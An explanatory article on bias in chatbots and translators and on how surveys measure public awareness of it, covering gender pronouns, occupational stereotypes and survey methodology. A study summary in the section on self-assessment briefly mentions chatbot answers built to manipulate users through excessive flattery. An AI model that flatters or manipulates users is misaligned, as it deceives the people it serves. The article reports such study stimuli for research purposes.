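# Public awareness of gender, religious and political bias in chatbots and translators

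## What is bias in a chatbot or translator, and what does it mean to be aware of it?

A machine translator, such as Google Translate or DeepL, turns text in one language into text in another. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, answers questions and writes on request. Both can treat people unevenly, a tendency researchers call bias. A translator may refer to a doctor as a man when the original text doesn't state the doctor's gender, and a chatbot may repeat a prejudice about Muslims or argue one party's case better than its rival's. Researchers have studied what the public knows about bias through surveys, interviews and tests, which do not all measure the same thing.

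### How patterns in text become assumptions

Developers build a translator by training a program on many sentences paired with human translations, so that it learns to produce the most likely wording in the other language. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, developers refine it, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they do not.

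A translation program can show gender bias without anyone writing a rule that, say, doctors are men. Hungarian has a single pronoun, ő, for "he" and "she", while an English sentence normally needs one or the other. Vanmassenhove (2024), in *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language*, reproduces Google Translate outputs in which the person who is clever, does research or earns a lot of money became "he", and the person who is beautiful, sews or bakes cakes became "she". The Hungarian sentences didn't specify gender, so the program chose whichever pronoun was more probable given its training text.

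The training text is itself unbalanced. Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues point out in *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* that women spoke only 30% of the sentences in Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings that developers often use to train translators. Training can also exaggerate the imbalance. Vanmassenhove describes an experiment in which researchers had models translate the text they were trained on. The masculine singular "président", already the most common form of the French word, became even more common, while the rare feminine plural "présidentes" became rarer and in some models disappeared.

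Gender is unusual because grammar often forces a chatbot or translator to specify it. Religious and political assumptions are less visible. They appear in the words a model associates with a group and in what its answers leave out.

### What counts as bias

*Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of research, explains that bias began as a measure of the distance between an expected value and a true one. In this strictest sense, the word implies no blame. Savoldi and colleagues use it in a moral sense, in which a biased translator discriminates "systematically and unfairly" against some people in favour of others. A broader definition, which also covers politics, is a tool's systematic tendency to portray or serve some groups or viewpoints differently from others without good reason.

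Because bias is systematic, it appears as a pattern across many outputs. Talukdar and Salmani (2026), in *AI, Bias, and Inclusion*, looked for such patterns with an audit, a test that gives a tool many controlled inputs and counts how the outputs differ. They had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, write 40 "day in the life" stories about each of nine occupations, without mentioning gender in the prompts. The construction worker was a man in 38 stories, the nurse a woman in 36, and the doctor a man in 27. A user who asks for one story about a doctor and gets a man can't tell from that story whether the tool is biased, since an even-handed tool would also produce a man half the time. Seeing the tendency requires counting many outputs, which ordinary users do not do.

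People also use "bias" for different kinds of fault. A stereotype applies a general belief about a group to someone the text never described that way. The belief can be flattering. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) includes positive and neutral stereotypes along with hostile ones. A factual error contradicts the source text or the record. A one-sided answer may be entirely true but leave out what the other side would have said. The examples below are invented.

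| | Stereotype | Factual error | One-sided answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | A story about an unnamed nurse makes the nurse a woman | A translator turns "my brother, a nurse" into a phrase for a female nurse | An answer about parental leave deals only with mothers |
| Religion | A thriller plot gives the bomber a Muslim name | A chatbot describes Sikhism as a branch of Islam | Advice on a family dilemma leaves out every religious view |
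| Politics | A sketch of a conservative voter makes him uneducated | A chatbot credits a law to the wrong party | An answer on the minimum wage gives only the case for raising it |

The religious example of a one-sided answer is called omissive bias and is the subject of *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026). The categories also overlap. Vanmassenhove found that Google Translate put "my husband is a kindergarten teacher" into Dutch with "kleuterjuf", a word for a woman. The stereotype produced a mistranslation that any Dutch speaker can see. The Hungarian examples contain no linguistic mistake, so someone checking them one at a time would find nothing wrong. Errors about a religion or a political party count as bias when they fall more heavily on one group than on another, not merely because of their subject.

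### Two kinds of harm

Representational harm means demeaning, stereotyping or erasing a group. Allocative harm means giving a group less of something useful, such as jobs, money or good service. Savoldi and colleagues give a translation example of each. The harm is representational when an automatically translated web page refers to women scientists by masculine job titles. It is allocative when a woman uses machine translation for her own biography and has to spend time correcting the masculine forms, because she gets worse service than a man would. Some papers, including *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), treat quality of service as a separate category.

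Whether a skew counts as allocative harm can depend on how the output is used. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) tested six models on decisions and found that five gave men a lower probability of the favourable answer. The paper counts this as allocative harm only if an application acts on the answer. Biased descriptions and biased allocation can also occur together. *Position is Power* (2025) examined the effect of putting a description of a person's group in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user types anything. Models then described the groups more negatively and also changed how they divided resources among them.

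It is less settled whether a stereotyped output is itself a harm or only a possible cause of one. Corvi and colleagues separate what a system does from its effects in the world, and place harm among the effects. But they hold that an output can entrench an unjust social hierarchy as soon as the system produces it, whether or not it changes a reader's mind. A stricter definition would require an effect such as a changed mind or a lost job, which is much harder to show with a survey.

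### The dispute over mirroring society

People disagree about what counts as "without good reason." *Justice After Identity* (2026) says that a judgment of bias presupposes a normative baseline, a view of how the output ought to look. Suppose nine in ten nurses in a country are women, and a chatbot makes nine in ten of its fictional nurses women. Whether the chatbot is biased depends on the baseline chosen.

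Many researchers consider a model biased if it mirrors real gender gaps between occupations. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) tested 22 models and treated their tendency to mirror society's gender split as a sign of bias from the training data. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025) likewise argues that such disparities need correcting, even where models imitate the real workforce. Several common measures assume this view. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) describes tests in which a fair model gives male and female words equal probability for every job. One reason for this view is that a statistic about nurses in general does not reveal the gender of a particular nurse. Another is the concern, which *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) takes from earlier work, that repeatedly showing an accurate picture of an unequal workforce can make the inequality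 look natural.

The opposing view is that a tool that departs from the facts misinforms people, even if the motive is kind. In February 2024, Google suspended its Gemini image generator after it produced black Vikings and Asian Nazis. This prompted Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) to study the conflict in *FACT-OR-FAIR*. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) cite a chatbot's false answer that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. They reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests and found that 32 were based on treating all groups alike, so a model could do well on those by ignoring real differences.

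Some of this disagreement goes away once the question is clear. Wang and colleagues distinguish questions about the world as it is from questions about the world as it should be, and both from prompts that leave the matter open, such as "The woman worked as". A request for a story about a nurse is also open, so people can disagree in good faith about the result. Huang and colleagues prove that, on any one set of questions, there is a trade-off between accuracy and evenness, because a model that always names the correct group cannot also spread its answers evenly across the groups. But a chatbot can give the true share of women in nursing when someone asks for it and still vary the gender of the nurses in its stories. A translator that offers a single version has to choose one pronoun, a problem it can avoid by offering both.

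In practice, many tools do not mirror job statistics. Vanmassenhove reports a study of sentences about jobs in 12 gender-neutral languages, in which Google Translate chose male pronouns more often than American employment figures would predict. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that stories tended to favour women instead. They had ten language models write 75 stories for each of 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. Yet in all ten models, the ranking of occupations from most female to most male followed people's stereotypes more closely than the labour data. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports that models reproduce a country's patterns when asked directly but lean male when they write media in local languages. Such outputs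 match neither an equal split nor the real one, so people who favour either standard have grounds to object.

This dispute complicates studies of awareness. A respondent who sees "she" used for a nurse and denies that it is bias may have noticed the word choice but be judging it against the other baseline.

### Three things called awareness

Stated awareness means agreeing in a survey that language tools or AI can be biased. *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (2025), a nationwide survey, measured something close to it by asking whether people had ever heard of bias issues. The examples given were the stereotype of the male doctor and female nurse, and prejudice against a religion or a political side. Someone who had only read a newspaper headline about bias could truthfully answer yes.

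A reported encounter is a person's statement that they have seen biased output themselves. Talukdar and Salmani asked 100 students at a university in Calgary both kinds of question. While 89% agreed that algorithms can be biased, 41% said they had experienced bias from an AI system, 17% said they had not, and 37% were unsure. "Unsure" is a reasonable answer, because it is hard to tell from one output whether a system is biased. Reported encounters also depend on who is reading. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people about ChatGPT's responses to prompts about men, women and non-binary people. Non-binary and transgender participants noted condescension and stereotypes, women noted emotional and traditional portrayals, and men had fewer concerns.

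Recognition means correctly telling biased from unbiased output in a test. This requires an answer key, which is easier to write for some cases than for others. Anyone can mark the Dutch kindergarten teacher example, but readers may disagree about which way a political answer leans.

Being aware of bias can mean believing that AI can be biased, remembering an encounter with bias, or recognizing it in an answer, and one does not guarantee the others. In a hypothetical example, Ana, a surgeon in Lisbon, has read an article about prejudice in AI and agrees in a survey that AI can be biased. She cannot recall a case of it, and when a researcher shows her pairs of answers and asks which is skewed, she does no better than guessing. In a second version, she never saw the article, but a translator once rendered her "I am a surgeon" with the masculine "cirurgião", which annoyed her enough to remember.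 She reports the encounter but denies that AI can be biased, because she thinks a computer has no opinions and the translation was a glitch. On the test, she misses every item that is not about women doctors. In a third version, she has neither read the article nor seen the mistranslation, but she has a good editor's eye. She picks out the skewed answers, though she has never heard of bias in software and doesn't remember encountering any.

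Some evidence from related subjects suggests that people's own accounts are a poor guide to what they can do. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, had 288 Taiwanese teachers and trainee teachers rate their own knowledge of AI and then answer 25 multiple-choice questions. Ratings and scores were only weakly correlated, with some teachers overrating themselves and others underrating themselves. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), 34 people compared neutral chatbot answers with manipulative ones across 11 scenarios. They recognised the manipulation in 83% of cases overall but in only half of those involving excessive flattery, and their self-rated AI literacy had no clear link with success. Neither study tested bias specifically, but both give good reason not to treat survey answers as a measure of ability.

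### Why trust is something else again

Knowing that a tool has a fault does not determine how a person will use it. "Trust" can mean believing a particular answer, relying on the tool in daily life, or approving of its use in decisions about people. Ana may believe the translator's medical vocabulary is correct, check its pronouns, use it every day, and still object strongly if her hospital uses a chatbot to choose whom to hire.

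The Calgary students look rather like her. While 62% said they used AI daily, 19% trusted it to make ethical decisions and 16% were comfortable with its use in hiring. These figures illustrate how people can use AI without trusting it with such decisions, but they are a poorer measure of public opinion because the sample came from one university and was 71% male. Gaba and colleagues separate trust in a chatbot's performance, roughly that it does the job well, from trust in its morality. The non-binary and transgender participants, who had also noted the condescension, scored higher than the others on trust in performance and about the same on trust in morality. There were only nine of them, but their answers are consistent, since someone can find a chatbot both useful and condescending.

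## How many people say that language tools can be biased?

Surveys on bias in AI usually find that most respondents have heard of it, believe in it or worry about it. These majorities range from just over half to nearly nine in ten, partly because researchers have put different questions to very different groups. Most of the surveys asked about AI in general, which includes hiring software and medical diagnosis as well as chatbots and translators. An Indonesian survey from late 2024 comes closer to answering the question because it asked about bias in language technology.

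### Having heard of bias

*What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* reports a survey mainly about which tools would help speakers of the country's more than 700 regional languages. One question near the end was about bias. The researchers used their professional contacts to reach language teachers, universities, journalists and regional-language groups, and collected 861 responses through an online form between 6 October and 5 December 2024. They included three check questions, such as one telling people to choose "strawberry" from a list of fruit, to catch bots and careless answers. Removing the responses that failed left 811.

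The 811 participants came from 35 of Indonesia's 38 provinces and spoke 70 local languages. But 83% were in the undergraduate or graduate education groups, and only 78 people were from Generation X or older. The percentages therefore apply to an educated and fairly young group, not to the Indonesian public as a whole.

Question 48 reads, in the paper's English version, "When using language technology, have you ever heard of bias issues?", followed by examples of gender, religious and political bias. The form offered four levels of knowledge as answers, although the question seems to call for a yes or a no. The levels in English are "very aware", "aware", "not too aware" and "not aware". The Indonesian words are closer to knowing a lot, knowing a fair amount, not knowing much and not knowing.

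The form offered the same four answers for a question about privacy and one about digital assistants giving false information. These results cover all 861 responses, including the 50 that the researchers later dropped.

| Answer | Bias | Privacy and security | False information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very aware | 16% | 16% | 36% |
| Aware | 39% | 41% | 38% |
| Not too aware | 25% | 25% | 13% |
| Not aware | 20% | 18% | 14% |

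The paper gives two totals for awareness of bias. The researchers count 448 people as aware (55% of valid responses) when comparing how much different groups want each tool, but 654 (81%) when discussing worry about AI. The larger total almost certainly includes people who chose "not too aware". Among all 861 responses, 473 people (55%) chose "very aware" or "aware", and adding the 216 who chose "not too aware" brings the total to 689 (80%), so the shares nearly match the paper's. The researchers seem to have used the broader count for false information too. They write that 87% of respondents knew digital assistants could be wrong, but only 74% chose one of the top two answers.

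Either total is defensible. A person who doesn't know much about bias has probably still heard of it, so 81% is a fair answer to the question as printed. But a quarter of the respondents said they knew little, so 55% is a safer figure for how many people know about bias. Only 16% claimed to know a lot. The survey has no separate figures for gender, religion or politics, because someone who had heard only about sexist translations would have given the same answer as someone who had heard only about prejudice against a religion.

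The share of respondents who were "very aware" that assistants can be wrong was more than twice the share who were "very aware" of bias. This makes sense if people learn about faults partly by running into them. A user can catch a false date or a made-up book by looking it up, but a tendency to portray doctors as men only appears over many answers. Experience can't be the whole explanation, though, because awareness of privacy problems was about as common as awareness of bias, and most people never see what happens to their data either.

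### Agreeing that AI can be biased

Talukdar and Salmani asked for opinions instead. In the winter semester of 2026, 100 students at Mount Royal University in Calgary rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Most (89%) agreed that AI can be biased, almost half of them strongly, and only one student disagreed. Nearly as many (86%) agreed that AI systems can pick up unintended biases from real-world data. Only 55% agreed with the more specific claim that the data used to train AI under-represents minorities, and a third took no position.

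Many of the students also had an idea of where bias comes from. Given a list of possible causes, 74% chose training data, 58% chose algorithms and 56% chose a lack of human oversight. Training data was a sensible top choice, although picking causes from a list is easier than explaining them.

These students were unusually likely to know such things. Ninety-five were under 30 and 87 used ChatGPT. Talukdar and Salmani think the high share of men reflects who enrols in the university's computing and mathematics programmes, where students may well have learned about the subject in class. The statements were about AI in general, but most of the students answered as regular chatbot users, and 57% used AI for personal tasks such as translation and planning.

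Far fewer, 41%, said they had experienced bias, and nearly as many were unsure. The survey did not ask the 41% to describe what had happened. They may have been thinking of a sexist story, a one-sided political answer or a face-recognition system that failed to recognise them.

Students gave more definite answers to a narrower question about accents. Only 3% said AI had treated them differently because of their accent, while 63% said it had not and 28% were unsure. Four students added an explanation, including one whose example was unrelated to accents. After the student described acne symptoms, ChatGPT began its reply with "As you are a Black male", though the student had never mentioned race. The student noticed this assumption because ChatGPT stated it, and would have had nothing to report if the chatbot had adjusted its advice without saying so.

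Talukdar and Salmani also asked what would help the students decide whether an AI system is biased. Only 34 answered. Seven mentioned stereotypes, including occupational ones, and five suggested audits or controlled tests, which are the methods researchers use. Another five thought bias was unavoidable, and one of them argued that a language model will always follow what the majority of people do. That student would count as aware of bias in a survey, but might see little point in looking for it in a particular answer.

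The survey allows only a rough comparison of men and women. Of the 28 women, 21 were concerned that training data under-represents minorities, compared with 33 of the 71 men. Talukdar and Salmani compared the sexes on 16 questions, and with that many comparisons one or two are likely to look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, none of the differences, including this seemingly large one, was statistically significant.

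### Worrying about bias

The largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), measured concern among 48,340 people in 47 countries. A University of Melbourne team ran it online with the accounting firm KPMG between November 2024 and January 2025. Slightly more than 1,000 people took part in each country, and in most countries they matched the adult population in age, gender and region. This makes the survey a much better guide to general opinion than the Indonesian or Canadian ones, although it is weaker in some poorer countries. The Nigerian respondents, for example, were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general, according to Stanford HAI's yearly review of the field, *AI Index Report 2026*.

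Respondents rated how concerned they were about each of 13 possible bad outcomes of AI. For "bias or unfair treatment", 68% felt at least moderate concern, the lowest share for any item on the list. By comparison, 85% were concerned about cybersecurity and 77% about inaccurate results. In every country, the item of least concern was either bias or damage to the environment.

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people may be less concerned about bias because they don't know that AI can absorb it from data. This is plausible and fits with the Indonesian respondents' greater awareness of false information. But some people who know about bias may still rate it low, because they don't expect to suffer from it or consider it minor compared with hacking. Conversely, someone who has never heard of biased AI may see "unfair treatment" on a list and find it worrying. The 68% therefore measures concern,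 and the share of people who know about bias could be higher or lower.

Bias was also the outcome that people had encountered least often. Nearly a third (31%) said they had personally experienced or observed it, compared with 54% for inaccurate results and 52% for misinformation. The share is lower than the 41% in Calgary, even though people here could count bias they had observed against someone else, while the Calgary students could count only bias they had experienced themselves. The students used AI a great deal and probably knew more about bias than most people, and either could explain their higher figure.

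Respondents also rated a list of benefits, and 54% said they had experienced or observed increased fairness, for example because AI reduces human bias. So more people reported seeing AI make things fairer than reported seeing it treat anyone unfairly. This suggests that people who think about AI and fairness don't mostly see AI as the problem. The same person could report both, since a job applicant might believe that software judged her more fairly than a prejudiced manager would have, and still notice that a chatbot makes every engineer in its stories a man.

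None of these figures is specifically about chatbots or translators. Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each person to answer questions about one of four things: generative AI (programs that produce text, images, audio or video), AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI systems in general. The 68% and the 31% combine all four groups. People asked about hiring software had an obvious reason to think of discrimination, perhaps a stronger one than people asked about a program that writes emails.

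Countries differed less in their concern about AI's risks than in the benefits they reported. Across all 13 risks taken together, the share of people with at least moderate concern ranged from 67% in China to 87% in Greece, and was almost the same in advanced economies (79%) as in emerging ones (78%). But 66% of people in emerging economies had seen AI increase fairness, compared with 43% in advanced economies. Gillespie and colleagues think AI may do more good where it fills gaps in services, for example where patients have little access to doctors. Their example is healthcare, but something similar could apply to fairness if the alternative to AI is an official who favours relatives or expects a bribe.

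### Trusting AI not to discriminate

Ipsos, a polling company, asks people whether they trust AI not to discriminate or show bias towards any group, and whether they trust other people not to. In 2025, an average of 54% trusted AI and 45% trusted people, according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025). Stanford HAI reports that the 2025 survey covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries and ran from 21 March to 4 April.

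The question is about trust, which is a matter of degree, so the result does not show that most people are unaware of bias in AI. A woman who knows that chatbots stereotype nurses may still expect a computer to treat her better than the average landlord would. The 46% who did not agree with the statement include people who had no opinion, so they cannot all be counted as thinking that AI discriminates.

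The 54% also seems hard to reconcile with the 68% who told Gillespie and colleagues that they were concerned about bias. If both figures held for one population, at least 22% of people would have to be concerned about biased AI and also trust it not to discriminate. People can hold both views, just as many trust their bank and still worry about fraud. The two surveys covered different countries, so the real overlap could be larger or smaller.

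Trust is lower in some English-speaking countries. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) found that 38% of Britons trust AI not to discriminate, and Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that 40% of New Zealanders do. Both figures are well below the previous year's international average. The gap is approximate because the countries Ipsos surveys, of which there were 32 in 2026, change over time.

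Low trust in AI among people in Britain and New Zealand may have little to do with bias. In Britain, 37% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, almost the same as the 38% who trusted AI not to discriminate. In New Zealand, the shares were 39% and 40%. Greater awareness of bias would not by itself explain why trust over privacy was similarly low, but a general suspicion of AI, or of the companies that sell it, would explain both results.

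### Chatbots or AI in general

What a survey about AI reveals about language tools depends on what respondents think "AI" means. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,119 US adults about this between 17 and 23 February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three in ten thought first of chatbots, either in general or by brand name, far more than any other technology. About one in ten thought of robots and science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, and 3% or 4% thought of search engines.

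An American who agrees that "AI can be biased" is therefore more likely to be thinking of a chatbot than of any other single technology, though most Americans think of something else first. Translators seem to come to mind even less often, since they are not among the common answers. Many people have used Google Translate for years and may not think of it as AI, so they could give a confident opinion about biased AI without connecting it to the pronouns in their translations.

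Public awareness of chatbots has also grown quickly. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of Americans had heard a lot about chatbots, up from 28% in August 2024, while the share who had heard at least a little rose from about seven in ten to about nine in ten. The Indonesian survey and most of the 47-country survey date from the last months of 2024. If awareness elsewhere grew at a similar rate, those surveys may now understate how many people have heard of bias, though people can hear more about chatbots without hearing about their faults.

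Surveys about chatbots avoid the confusion over what counts as AI, but they don't necessarily ask about bias. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025, after explaining what an AI chatbot is. The questions covered how people use chatbots, whether they trust the accuracy of the information and how they feel about the technology. Although 70% said they were worried about the potential risks, no question mentioned bias, so the data don't distinguish worries about sexist answers from worries about losing a job.

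The American survey has a similar gap. Gottfried and colleagues asked people who don't use chatbots about five possible reasons: lack of interest, privacy, inaccurate answers, not knowing how to use them and fear of being judged. Six in ten called lack of interest a major reason, and privacy and accuracy came next. Bias was not one of the five, so the survey could not identify people who avoid chatbots because of it.

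## How far do the answers depend on how the question is asked?

A change of wording can move a survey result by 20 percentage points or more. After the 2008 American presidential election, pollsters asked people which issue had mattered most to their vote. 58% chose the economy from a list of five issues, but only 35% said the economy when they had to name an issue themselves. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, a guide to the organisation's methods, describes this and several similar experiments. The experiments are about politics, so they give only a rough idea of how wording affects surveys about bias.

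### Examples inside the question

In *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?*, the question asking whether people had heard of bias included examples of it. After the example about male doctors and female nurses, the researchers pointed out that there are also female doctors and male nurses.

The examples help people recognise the problem if they know about sexist translations but have never called them "bias". They also introduce the problem to everyone else, and someone who finds the doctor example believable may then claim to have heard of it. Both effects raise the figure, but only the first makes it more accurate. Researchers can measure the combined effect by showing the examples to a random half of the respondents, a method Pew Research Center often uses. This comparison isn't possible for Indonesia, where everyone filled in the same form. Asking people where they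 had heard about bias would help to show which effect was larger.

Earlier questions can affect the answers too. Before the bias question, the Indonesian respondents had answered questions about data protection, privacy and false information. In December 2008, 88% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with how things were going in the country when pollsters had just asked them about President Bush's performance, compared with 78% when they had not. A series of questions about the faults of technology could likewise make people more likely to say they know of another.

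The Indonesian respondents also had to give an email address or phone number, which the researchers used to award prizes. A language teacher who had received the form from a professional contact might not have wanted to look uninformed. Pew Research Center notes that, for a similar reason, people overstate how often they go to church and how likely they are to vote.

### Agreeing that AI "can be" biased

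Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) measured this by randomly giving each person one of two opposite versions of a claim. For example, some people judged the statement that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and others the statement that he had not. Without acquiescence bias, both groups would be equally likely to believe in the endorsement. Averaged over all the claims, the positive wording raised belief by about 12 points among 2,193 people from one online survey panel, and by about 5 points among 3,036 people from a better one.

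If the tendency to agree is equally strong in both versions, each version is off by half the gap, or roughly 3 to 6 points. Taking 6 points from the 89% of Calgary students who agreed that AI can be biased leaves 83%, still a large majority. The same correction would reduce the 55% who thought training data under-represents minorities to 49%, just under half. These corrections are rough because the effect varies between questions and groups of people. On one question, Cruz and colleagues found a gap of nearly 25 points among people on the lower-quality panel who said they had a postgraduate degree. They attribute this to inattentive and dishonest respondents, since the higher-quality panel showed no such gap.

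The wording "can be" probably contributed more to the 89% agreement. Anyone who thinks AI systems are ever biased should agree that AI can be biased, whether they have in mind one system in a thousand or all of them. The statement is so hard to deny that agreement from 89 students is less surprising than disagreement from one. The students did not rate a claim that AI *is* biased, which would have been about how these systems normally behave.

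Even a question about whether AI "is biased" doesn't specify what to compare it with. *People's Perceptions Toward Bias and Related Concepts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey of 77 people. Most of them agreed that machine-generated text is gender-biased, but half thought that programs avoid gender bias at least as well as humans do. A newspaper could use this survey to report either widespread alarm or widespread confidence.

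### Leaving out "don't know"

When the Indonesian researchers asked whether existing AI protects personal data adequately, 31% of respondents chose "do not know". The bias question had no separate "do not know" option, but its lowest answer, which the paper translates as "not aware", uses the same Indonesian words as "do not know". The omission therefore matters less, because unsure people could choose that answer, though the researchers would then count their doubt as ignorance.

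Leaving out an "unsure" option would have made a bigger difference in Calgary, where Talukdar and Salmani asked students whether they had experienced bias. Of the 100 students, 41 said yes and 37 said they were unsure. If those 37 had had to choose yes or no, the share saying yes could have been anywhere from 41% to 78%. Among only the students who gave a definite answer, 71% said yes.

A middle answer such as "neutral" is a poor substitute for "don't know". A third of the students chose it for the statement about minorities in training data. Some may have found the evidence balanced, while others may have had no idea what the data contain. Offering "not sure" does not remove acquiescence bias either. Cruz and colleagues offered that answer to a random half of their respondents, and on the better panel the effect of the wording was strongest among those who were offered it.

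### "AI" or a named tool

People can respond differently to a broad category and to one thing within it. In January 2002, 34% of Americans said it was more important for President Bush to focus on foreign policy than on domestic policy. When pollsters replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", 52% chose it, even though fighting terrorism abroad is part of foreign policy.

Asking about "Google Translate" instead of "AI" could raise or lower the share of people who say they have heard of bias. It might remind one person of a wrong pronoun but rule out the hiring software that another had in mind. The Indonesian term "language technology" is narrower than "AI", but the form had already asked about six kinds of tool, including search engines, and its examples of bias mentioned only "computers". Since 98% of respondents had used a search engine and 79% a digital assistant, some may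 have been thinking of Google Search when they said they had heard of bias.

### Who answered

Even a perfectly worded question gives a misleading figure if the people who answer it don't represent the public. Pollsters usually publish a margin of error, which allows for chance in who is selected. For a simple random sample, it is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people. For 41% of 100 people, the margin is just under 10 points, so the range is about 31% to 51%. If researchers drew many random samples and calculated a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would include the true share.

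This calculation assumes that everyone in the population had the same chance of being picked. The Calgary students, 71% of them men, were not chosen that way, and the formula doesn't measure how far their answers differ from those of Canadians in general, or even from those of the university's other students.

Weighting the answers can correct some imbalances. Among the students, 55% agreed about minorities (75% of the women and 46% of the men), so giving the sexes equal weight would raise the figure to 61%. But the new figure would rely heavily on the answers of just 28 women, and researchers can't use weighting to learn what people outside the university think.

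A larger sample doesn't solve the problem either. For the 55% of 811 Indonesians who counted as aware of bias, the formula gives a margin of error of only 3 or 4 points. But it doesn't account for how educated the sample was because of recruitment through professional contacts. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of people with degrees know about bias and 30% of people without them do. A sample with 83% graduates would then give 55%, while the true figure for a country where one adult in ten has a degree would be 33%, a difference several times the margin of error.

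Some respondents also don't read the questions. Talukdar and Salmani included one item that only tested attention, and 15 of the 100 students failed it. They kept all 15 in their main results because a student might have misread the item. The gap between average agreement with three statements about bias and with four about trusting AI or the people behind it was 57 points for all students and 64 for those who passed. The gap for the 15 who failed must therefore have been only about 19 points, as one would expect if many of them were answering carelessly.

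Another weakness of the test was that anyone who strongly agreed with everything would have passed, because the correct response was "strongly agree". Cruz and colleagues found that even people on the lower-quality panel who passed all the attention checks gave some misleading results, so removing those who fail doesn't guarantee good data.

### When people misreport what they have met

Someone can read a question carefully, answer honestly and still be wrong about having met bias. Two numbers describe how often this happens. Sensitivity is the share of people who have met bias and say so. Specificity is the share of people who have not met it and don't claim to have done so. Together they determine what a survey finds:

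observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

The table applies this to the 41% of Calgary students who said they had experienced bias. It assumes a sensitivity of 60%, meaning that 60% of people who have experienced bias report it, and uses two values of specificity. All three values are illustrative, not measured.

| Out of 100 people | Specificity 0.8 | Specificity 0.65 |
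|---|---|---|
| Have met bias | 52.5 | 24 |
| Have met it and say so | 31.5 | 14.4 |
| Have not met it but say they have | 9.5 | 26.6 |
| Total who say they have met it | 41 | 41 |

The same survey result could therefore mean that about 53% of people have encountered bias, or only 24%. In the second case, most of the people who report it are mistaken. If specificity were as low as 0.59, 41% could report bias even if nobody had encountered it. Even with a random sample, correcting for misreporting increases the margin of error from about 10 points to 24 in the first case and 39 in the second.

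Survey answers could be wrong in either direction. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 38 students wrote restaurant reviews with predictive text that researchers had skewed towards positive or negative phrases. The skew affected how positive the reviews were, and some students felt that the suggestions were guiding their writing, but they did not describe this as bias. If a survey had asked whether they had encountered bias, they might have answered no. Someone who gets a single story about a male doctor, however, may take it for bias and answer yes. Tests of whether people can recognise biased output give some idea of how common each mistake is, but people may notice more in a test than in daily use.

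### The search for a tested scale

Psychologists often measure an attitude with a validated scale, a set of questions tested to check that the answers are consistent with each other and measure something distinct. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 15 studies and says that none used a validated scale to measure how people experience bias.

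For that review, Wang and colleagues searched two computing databases in August 2023. They found that only two of the 15 studies defined bias or a related term and that standardised measurements were lacking. The statement about validated instruments is a later interpretation of their findings.

The result is weaker evidence about research on perceived bias than it seems, because many of the 15 studies were about something else. In one, radiologists judged medical reports that ChatGPT had simplified. In another, visitors to a mental health website used a language model to rethink negative thoughts. One of the two definitions was of "automation bias", people's habit of relying too much on a machine, which is a fault in the user. There was little reason to use a scale of perceived bias in these studies. The search is also more than three years old, so it can't show that no such scale exists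 now.

Amat-Lefort and colleagues built a set of survey statements and tested it on 1,343 people in seven Western countries who used chatbots for emotional support. They started with eight statements and kept five. These cover whether the chatbot respects the user's views, understands the user's cultural context, and avoids biased assumptions about the user's religious or cultural background, gender and sexual orientation. Answers to the five were consistent with one another, scoring 0.84 out of a maximum of 1.

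The scale suits its purpose but would be a poor measure of public awareness. It has no statement about politics, and it covers only how a chatbot treats the user, so a woman could give a perfect score to a chatbot that makes every fictional surgeon a man. Agreeing with any of the five statements also means calling the chatbot unbiased, so people who tend to agree with everything will rate it as fairer than they think it is. They will also agree that they trust it, which could create a link between trust and perceived fairness, or exaggerate a real one. Amat-Lefort and colleagues recommend comparing scores with measured bias, but did not do so themselves.

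### A better questionnaire

A questionnaire about bias should start with an open question, before any other question can suggest an answer. Later questions should name the tools and cover gender, religion and politics separately, because Pew Research Center advises asking about one thing at a time. The questions below are invented examples.

| What to measure | Possible question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
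| Whether bias comes to mind | What problems, if any, have you heard of with chatbots such as ChatGPT? | In the person's own words |
| Having heard of a bias | Before today, had you heard of translators such as Google Translate treating men and women differently? | Yes, no or not sure; if yes, what had you heard? |
| Belief about a bias | Which is closer to your view: chatbots usually treat the political parties fairly, or they usually favour one side? | First view, second view or don't know |
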